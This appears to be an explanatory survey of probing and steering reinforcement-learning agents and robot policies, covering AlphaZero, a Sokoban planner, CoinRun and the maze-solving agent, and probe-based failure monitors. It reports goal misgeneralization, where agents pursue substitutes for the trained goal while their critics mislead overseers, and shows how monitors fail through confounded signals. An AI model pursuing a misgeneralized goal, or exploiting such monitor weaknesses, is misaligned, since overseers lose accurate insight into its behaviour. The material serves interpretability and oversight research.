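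The probe predicted whether both flags were lying away from their bases with an AUC of 91%, compared with 70% for the same probe on an agent trained only against copies of itself. Whether both flags are away is a fact about the whole game that the agent often cannot see in its current view, so the stronger agent had evidently gathered information over time. The questions the researchers quote are about flags, teammates and places, not the score or the time left.

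Jaderberg and colleagues also found that single units could represent the status of a flag. They searched for units whose activation, compared with a single threshold, predicted the answer to a yes-or-no question about the game with more than 97% accuracy. The main agent had four such units, including one that was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag. Early in training, after 45,000 games, this kind of information was spread over many units, but by about 200,000 games a single unit carried it.

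A single unit is an unusually simple linear direction, but 97% accuracy is less impressive for rare events. If a teammate held the flag 5% of the time, always answering "no" would be 95% accurate. The recovery measure corrects for the most common answer, so 97% accuracy would score only 0.4. The game also shows the flags' status on screen. One unit that tracked whether an opponent held a flag was sensitive first to the opponents, then to the on-screen information once the flag had returned to its base. These units may therefore combine memory with reading a display, much as an Atari agent might read its score.

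### Chess evaluations

A chess network has to infer who is ahead from the position, because the board displays no score. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* tests whether AlphaZero's network encodes the evaluations of Stockfish 8, which include a total score for the position and separate scores for factors such as material, king safety and threats. The researchers trained probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested those for continuous quantities on another 30,000. They repeated this for each of the 20 residual blocks and at many points in AlphaZero's training.

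The probes were flattened ones, with 16,384 inputs per block. To prevent them from fitting chance patterns, training minimised

$$\text{mean squared error} + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|,$$

where $w_i$ are the probe's weights. The second term makes every nonzero weight costly, so the probe relies on a small share of the activations.

For Stockfish's total score, R² was very low early in training and rose substantially only after 16,000 training steps. From 64,000 steps on, it exceeded 0.75 after ten blocks, and it levelled off at about 128,000 steps. A second training run gave similar results. Because the probe recovered so little from the network at the start, most of the information it recovered later came from training. The explanation given for Atari, that random convolutions preserve enough of the input, therefore cannot account for the final accuracy.

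Although this total depends on the game phase, the result does not show that AlphaZero has a direction for phase. A player who is a queen ahead scores well in both the middlegame and the endgame evaluation, so a probe could predict much of the total without any information about phase. A probe for Stockfish's phase weight, or for the difference between its middlegame and endgame scores, would test this more directly.

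Each player's material, measured as a simple piece count, was easy to predict at every stage, even from the raw input. But the difference between the two counts became predictable only after training, and more so in later blocks. This is strange because the difference between two linear functions is also linear, so an ordinary linear probe could compute it exactly from the input. The penalty on the weights must have prevented this. A likely reason is that each player's count falls a long way during a game, while the difference stays near zero in most positions. Predicting the difference therefore reduces the squared error less but still requires many nonzero weights. The later blocks probably represent the difference more compactly, so a probe needs only a few weights to predict it.

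By contrast, R² for Stockfish's own material score, which also includes terms that depend on the position, peaked in an early block of well-trained networks and then fell sharply. The same happened with its scores for threats and for imbalances between different types of pieces. The researchers suggest that the network uses such information for further computation and then discards it, or stores it in a nonlinear form. AlphaZero has less protection against such losses than KataGo because it applies a ReLU after each block adds its result to its input, while KataGo applies ReLUs only inside the blocks. Probing only the last block would have missed much of this information.

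The largest errors in predicting the total score also had a pattern. Among the most extreme 0.05% of errors in the tenth block, White could capture Black's queen in all 12 cases where the probe's score was better for White than Stockfish's. Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't need to account for this, because its search will examine the capture anyway. AlphaZero's network apparently accounts for at least the next move. An R² below 1 can therefore mean that the network's assessment differs from the quantity the researchers chose, and in these positions the network's assessment was more useful.

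The researchers also used human concepts to predict AlphaZero's value output. Material was the main predictor early in training, and king safety and mobility became important only later. These results link the concepts to the value estimate only by correlation.

### What the baselines can rule out

Probing an untrained network tests whether training created the information. For the DRC's value, this would mean running the recorded frames through a randomly initialised DRC and using its activations to predict the trained critic's output. Taufeeque and colleagues report no such comparison, so their R² of 97.7% to 99.7% shows that the value is easy to read but not how much of that is due to training. A high R² also does not show whether the critic is right, because the target is the critic's own output.

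A probe on the raw input tests whether the network computed anything beyond what was already there. In Sokoban, the image shows which boxes still need to be moved, which alone should predict part of the value. The 2025 study by Taufeeque and colleagues includes such a baseline for the path channels. They modelled each channel using visible features, such as targets and boxes, together with the future movements of the boxes and the agent. For channels that store box movements, predicted and actual activations had a 66% correlation. With only the visible features, they report correlations below 20% for all channels. Correlations that low are hard to explain for channels that mark the targets, since targets are visible, but for the box channels the contrast is good evidence that they hold a plan and not just a copy of the image.

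The baseline has to be as capable as the probe, or it will make the network look better than it is. In AlphaZero, the penalised probe predicted material difference poorly from the input, although it can be computed exactly as a linear function of the input. Beating that baseline showed only that the network represented the quantity more compactly.

The AlphaZero researchers also trained probes to predict random numbers. No probe should succeed at this on new positions, so the test can reveal overfitting or a leak between the training and test data. Leaks are a particular risk with agents because neighbouring frames are so similar. Jaderberg and colleagues avoided this by splitting the data by whole episodes. For the DRC, the validation set was 20% of the time steps, so steps from the same level could have appeared in both the training and validation sets. A flattened probe with 6,400 inputs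 might then work partly by identifying the level instead of decoding the value.

None of these baselines deals with confounding, where a probe predicts one quantity by reading another. Taufeeque and colleagues found that their own earlier probes for the DRC's plan had put weight on channels that were only correlated with the plan, as well as on the path channels. The AlphaZero researchers point out that testing on held-out positions does not solve the problem either, because a confounder that predicts the quantity in the training data usually predicts it just as well in the test data.

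### Separating score from time

Score and elapsed time are especially easy to confuse, since both tend to rise throughout a game. If their correlation is 0.95, a linear function of time predicts the score with an R² of $0.95^2$, or about 0.90. A network may therefore represent elapsed time but not the score, even if a probe for the score has an R² of 0.90.

A fairer measure is how much of the remaining variation the activations explain. Let $R^2_t$ be the result from time alone and $R^2_{t+a}$ the result from time and activations together. The share that the activations add is

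$$\frac{R^2_{t+a} - R^2_t}{1 - R^2_t}.$$

If adding the activations to a clock-only baseline raises R² from 0.90 to 0.95, they explain about half of the variation in score that the clock leaves unexplained, whereas a rise to 0.91 means they explain only about a tenth. If score has a curved relationship with time, the baseline must be able to fit that curve. Otherwise, a network that encodes only time, but nonlinearly, could appear to encode the score.

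Researchers can also compare only frames from the same time step. Suppose that at step 500, some runs have 90 points and others 110. Elapsed time is the same in all of them, so a probe that predicts the difference must be using something else. It could still be using something visible that varies with the score, such as the number of enemies left, which would need its own baseline.

Balancing the data between high and low values only slightly weakens the link between score and time. If both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.95, only about 10% of frames combine an above-average score with a below-average time, or the reverse. Selecting frames so that all four combinations of high and low are equally common lowers the correlation only to about 0.88, because the mismatched frames lie close to both averages. Breaking the link requires much finer matching, which leaves little data.

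Changing the game is more reliable. A researcher can start episodes with random scores, pause the agent so that time passes without points, or edit the display, as in the Amidar experiments. The researcher should train the probe on ordinary games and then test it, without retraining, on games where score and time are independent. If both quantities are scaled to have a variance of 1 in both sets of games, a probe that reads the score perfectly will still have an R² of 1. A probe that reads only the clock will predict 0.95 times the scaled time. Its mean squared error will be $1 + 0.95^2$, or about 1.90, so its R² will be −0.90, which is worse than always predicting the average score.

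The DRC already allows a version of this test, because Taufeeque and colleagues can give it extra thinking steps, during which it receives the same image repeatedly and its actions have no effect. Elapsed time then increases while the board stays the same. If a probe tracks elapsed time rather than box positions, its output should increase with these steps. But the network's plan also changes during these steps, so an increase could reflect a more complete plan rather than elapsed time. Varying the number of steps after the plan has stopped changing would help to distinguish the two.

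## Monitoring the abstract variables an agent tracks

Pardo and colleagues trained several simulated robots, one of which learned to throw itself forward just before its time limit. That robot had a clock in its input, but an agent that keeps time internally could learn the same behavior, and an overseer who could read the agent's internal count would know when to expect it. A Go program's estimate of the score could explain a sudden run of safe moves, and a robot's estimate of its progress could show that it is stuck.

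To monitor an abstract variable, a probe needs more than a high R². It has to stay accurate in situations missing from its training data, where an overseer most needs it. It also has to respond to the variable itself, not to another that usually changes with it, as elapsed time does with score. An overseer who wants to predict or explain the agent's actions also needs evidence that the agent uses the variable to choose them. This evidence is unnecessary for a monitor that only forecasts failure, since any signal that reliably precedes failure is enough.

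### Reading a plan and changing it

The best evidence on whether an agent uses the information a probe reads comes from the DRC's plans. Taufeeque and colleagues used their 2024 probe for box movements to edit these plans, and about half of the edits changed the action as intended. Some of the failures were reasonable, because the edit called for a push that would have trapped a box against a wall. The researchers therefore also computed a best-case score, which counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without trapping the box.

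In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues applied a similar standard to channels they had identified by inspecting the network directly.

| What the edit was meant to change | Edit through a probe | Edit through identified channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 82.5% | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 20.7% | 53.2% |

The channels did more than twice as well for agent movement, but for box movement the difference is small and the margins of error overlap. Edits made using the 2024 probe for the next box the agent would push worked in at most 15.1% of cases.

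Taufeeque and colleagues blame the weight that the probes gave to channels merely correlated with the plan. The same problem could affect a probe for a scalar. Suppose channel A holds the elapsed time and influences the policy, while channel B holds the score and does not. In ordinary games, they rise together from 0 to 100, so a probe for time that puts a weight of 0.2 on A and 0.8 on B is perfectly accurate. But the smallest edit that raises its reading by 10 adds 2.9 to A and 11.8 to B, so the policy responds as if about three steps had passed instead of ten. The probe also fails as a monitor, because if the agent gets stuck and 50 steps pass without a point, the reading rises by only 10.

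Scalars are probably more vulnerable to this than plans. Time, score and the number of pieces change together in almost every game, whereas the direction in which a box leaves a given square varies widely between levels. The agent may also store a copy of a scalar on every square. Editing one square can be enough to redirect a box, but it would then leave the scalar's other copies unchanged.

Experiments that steer a time, score or phase direction in a convolutional agent are hard to find. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) steers a small gridworld policy that had learned only to reach the goal, changing which of two routes it tends to take. But that policy has no convolutions, and a choice of route is not a quantity like time or score.

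### Tracking a quantity without pursuing it

An agent can use a quantity without trying to change it. KataGo takes komi into account when it chooses moves, but no move can affect komi. A probe cannot show whether an agent is trying to raise a quantity that it can affect, such as the score.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues studied agents that keep their skills in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal. They trained agents on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them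 wherever they were.

The success rate alone can hide the failure, because an agent often runs into the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin at the end collected 59.13% of the moved coins, and a baseline agent collected 55.50%. The small difference might exist only because the first agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The critic's value estimate would also have misled an overseer. Langosco and colleagues compared the estimate on 950 images with and without a visible coin. It was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall permeable, the estimate was highest just before the wall. This suggests that the agent should stop there, but it kept going in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The critic and the policy had learned different substitutes for the coin, so even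 a perfect readout of the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

In another of their games, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, so it could reasonably track how many keys it holds. Only opening chests earns a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. It sometimes tried to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top right of the screen. A probe for the number of keys held could be accurate in both versions of the game without revealing that the agent was collecting keys it had no use for.

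In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside a convolutional agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top right 5×5 squares. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top right corner. Three distances between the cheese, the corner and the point where the two routes divide predicted the agent's choice with 82.4% accuracy. Always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time, so the distances recovered only 0.38 of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy.

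About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels mark the location of the cheese. To test these channels, Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in them with those from another maze. The most likely action at the dividing point changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the location of the cheese. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze.

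An overseer could read the cheese's location from these channels but still couldn't tell whether the agent was heading for it. When the researchers copied in activations from a maze where the cheese was far from the corner, the agent ignored the cheese.

The study also shows why steering tests should run in both directions. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector" by taking the activations for a maze with cheese and subtracting those for the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector during play made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the top right corner affected behavior only when added. If the policy used a single direction for a scalar in a simple way, adding and subtracting a small amount of that direction should have opposite effects.

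### A planner whose plans leave out their length

Taufeeque and colleagues make the stronger claim that the DRC is a mesa-optimizer, a term Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. If they are right, researchers might be able to read an agent's goal from its activations and compare it with the goal it was trained for.

Their argument rests on how the network plans. It extends possible paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, by about one square per convolution. When a path meets an obstacle, negative activations spread back along the path and can erase it. When two paths compete, the one with the stronger activations suppresses the other. The researchers compare these activations to a value function because the activations determine which path the agent takes.

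The activations don't represent the length of a path. The DRC usually chooses short paths because they take fewer convolutions to complete, and it tends to choose the first path completed. To confirm this, the researchers built a level with a path of 13 squares and another of 7, and started the network with both paths almost complete. The network chose the longer path when each was missing two squares, but the shorter path when the longer one was missing three and the shorter one two.

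The agent's preference for short paths comes from the timing of its computation. The preference affects the agent's choices in ordinary levels, but a probe could not find it as a stored variable. The critic's estimate does depend on the number of steps left, so an overseer could read that estimate accurately and wrongly conclude that the agent compares path lengths before choosing a path.

Whether the DRC is a "mesa-optimizer" depends partly on how the term is defined. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as producing several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best, and concluded with low confidence that the DRC does not do this. Researchers later found competition between paths in the DRC, which is closer to search, but the path with the strongest activations may not have the best outcome.

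The DRC is good evidence that researchers can read an agent's plan and edit that plan to change what the agent does. The evidence for reading goals is weaker. The researchers already knew what the agent was trained to do, and they discovered its unusual treatment of length by analysing the weights and building a special level. A monitor that only recorded activations during ordinary play would have missed it.

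### Monitors for robot policies

Robotics researchers have already built a monitor around one scalar. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, used π0.5, a robot-control model that receives camera images, the robot's joint readings and a written instruction. They recorded its activations on 300 successful demonstrations, averaged them over all tokens and trained a linear probe to predict the fraction of time left, $1 - t/T$. During a new task, the monitor compares the probe's reading $\hat{\zeta}_t$ with the value expected at that step:

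$$s_t = \hat{\zeta}_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the average length of a successful episode. Suppose $\mu$ is 100 and the robot gets stuck. If the reading is still 0.7 at step 80, when it should be 0.2, then $s_t$ is 0.5. The monitor raises an alarm when $s_t$ passes a threshold.

On new successful episodes, the probe's R² was 0.83. The researchers tested the monitor on 600 simulated episodes, half of them failures. Using the highest value of $s_t$ in each episode, the monitor ranked a failed episode above a successful one 90.9% of the time, and 90.0% of the time on tasks missing from its training data. With a threshold that gave false alarms in 5% of successful episodes, it caught 19% of the failures by halfway through the episode and 64% by the end.

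Those rates would mean many false alarms for a reliable robot. In the test, about 93% of alarms would be correct because half of the episodes failed. If only 5% failed, about 40% of alarms would be correct.

Results on a real robot varied by task. The monitor ranked a moment after a failure above a successful moment 92% of the time when the robot moved an open bag of candy, but 26% of the time when it poured coffee beans, which is worse than guessing. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spilled beans cover too little of the image to change the activations much. But the score for pouring rose to 84% when the probe was trained only on other tasks, so this can't be the whole explanation. With only 20 episodes per task, chance may have contributed to these results.

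The elapsed time in the formula could also account for some of the monitor's success. Failed episodes usually run until the time limit, so even a probe with a constant reading would give them higher scores than successful episodes. The researchers did not compare their monitor with one that used only elapsed time. They did test the same method on the activations of three other models, and it scored 61% to 88%, compared with 93% for π0.5 in that test, so the activations must matter as well.

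The method may fail in an agent with memory. π0.5 receives only the current observation, so its activations cannot contain a count of steps, and the probe has to estimate progress from information about the scene. A recurrent agent may also track elapsed time. Elapsed time predicts progress well in successful episodes, so the probe might learn to use it. If the agent then got stuck, $\hat{\zeta}_t$ would keep falling as it does in successful episodes, and the monitor would not detect the problem.

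In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on π0.5 to read features such as how the robot would grasp an object, then used them to change the model's behaviour. Whenever a reading left a chosen range, they made the smallest edit that brought it back. This edit adds the same vector to every token, just as the smallest edit for a pooled probe adds the same vector to every square of a map.

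| Desired behaviour | Unedited model | Changed instruction | Edited activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base (simulation) | 28% | 40% | 73% |
| Grasp a full mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 74% |
| Choose a banana over a metal fork for a blender | 52% | 40% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl over a plastic one for an oven | 48% | 62% | 100% |

The edits improved all four behaviours, which is good evidence that the model uses something along these directions. But the method guarantees only that the probe's reading stays in range. About a quarter of the grasps were still wrong even though the reading was always right, so an overseer who edits activations still has to check the behaviour.

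Steering an agent towards activations that a classifier associates with failure can improve its performance. In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to distinguish successful from failed episodes, then steered π0.5 along the classifiers' weights. This raised the average success rate on 15 unfamiliar tasks from 44.4% to 66.2%, while steering along a random direction gave 44.0%. They chose the sign of the edit separately for each task. In five of the 12 tasks that improved, the better sign moved the activations towards what the classifier had labelled failure. In one of these, putting milk in a basket, success rose from 19.3% to 72.7%, but an overseer who treated the classifier's output as a measure of danger would have rejected the edit.

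These robot policies are transformers, so the results may not fully apply to convolutional agents. In a convolutional agent, information spreads square by square, and zero padding distorts a uniform edit near the edges. If the agent has recurrent maps, an edit can persist in memory or disappear at the next tick, depending on the gates. The robot models also trained on large collections of images and text before learning to act, which may have given them clearer linear features than training on a single game would.

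### A protocol for one number

Suppose researchers want to monitor elapsed time in a Sokoban agent. The existing DRC is a poor subject because its random time limit made an exact count less useful, so they train a new DRC with a fixed limit of 100 steps and no clock. In some training episodes, they pause the game by repeating the same image and ignoring the agent's actions, so that the agent is used to pauses.

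**Find a choice that should depend on time.** Imagine a board with two boxes left. Pushing the nearer box onto a target takes 5 steps but makes the level unsolvable. The full solution takes 25 steps and places no box in the first 10. Ignoring discounting, the two plans are worth:

| Steps left | Quick push | Full solution |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 − 4 = −3 | 12 − 2.5 = 9.5 |
| 10 | 1 − 1 = 0 | −1 |

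The researchers pause the game on such boards until step 60 or step 90 and see which plan the agent chooses. If it makes the same choices at both times, the policy does not use elapsed time on these boards, even if a probe can read it.

They average each of the 64 memory channels in each of the three layers over the grid after the third tick of each step, and train a linear probe to predict elapsed time from the resulting 192 numbers. They train it on ordinary episodes without pauses and never split a level's steps between the training and test data. They also train a probe on the flattened channels, without averaging, in case the network stores elapsed time in a corner or in a pattern that averages to zero.

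The controls for the probe are the same probe on an untrained DRC and a baseline that uses only visible facts, such as the number of boxes on targets. The most important test uses episodes with pauses. During a 30-step pause, the probe's reading should rise by 30.

The researchers edit the agent's memory at step 60 on a test board so that the probe gives its reading from step 90 on a different level. They add the same vector to the memory at every square, using the smallest vector that produces this reading. For comparison, they repeat the swap with a reading from step 60 on a different level, which should change little, as in the maze study. They also add random vectors of the same size and try the reverse swap, editing the memory at step 90 to produce a reading from step 60.

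Using readings from real episodes matters because an arbitrary edit can control a network without revealing how it normally works. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that if swaps succeed, the model can be controlled, but successful steering does not imply that swaps would work. For example, if a unit always has the same value, forcing it to a new value may change the agent's behaviour, but swapping it between episodes does nothing.

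Editing activations along a straight line can also fail if the activations follow a curve as time passes. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares straight edits with edits that stay on such a curve, and the researchers can make the same comparison here.

Suppose the agent chooses the quick push on 10% of boards at step 60 and 80% at step 90. If the swap raises the step-60 rate to 66%, it reproduces $(66-10)/(80-10)$, or 80%, of the real effect of time.

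| Reading during pauses | Effect of the swap | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Large in both directions | The probe reads a time signal that the policy uses on these boards |
| Correct | None | The probe reads a time signal that the policy doesn't use, or the policy uses another copy |
| Wrong | Large | The direction includes something else that affects the choice, such as progress on the board |
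| Wrong | None | The probe is not a useful monitor of time |

In the second case, checking whether the swap changes the critic's estimate would show whether the agent uses the signal only to predict reward. If the agent's choices depend on time but no swap along the probe's direction reproduces that dependence, the next step is to try the curved edit or the flattened probe.

Elapsed time rises whatever the agent does, so the agent cannot pursue it. A monitor for score would need one more experiment that separates score from reward, as CoinRun separated the coin from the end of the level. The researchers could place an object away from the agent's usual route that raises the displayed score but earns no reward. If the agent goes out of its way to reach this object, but ignores an identical one that leaves the score unchanged, it is probably pursuing the score itself.
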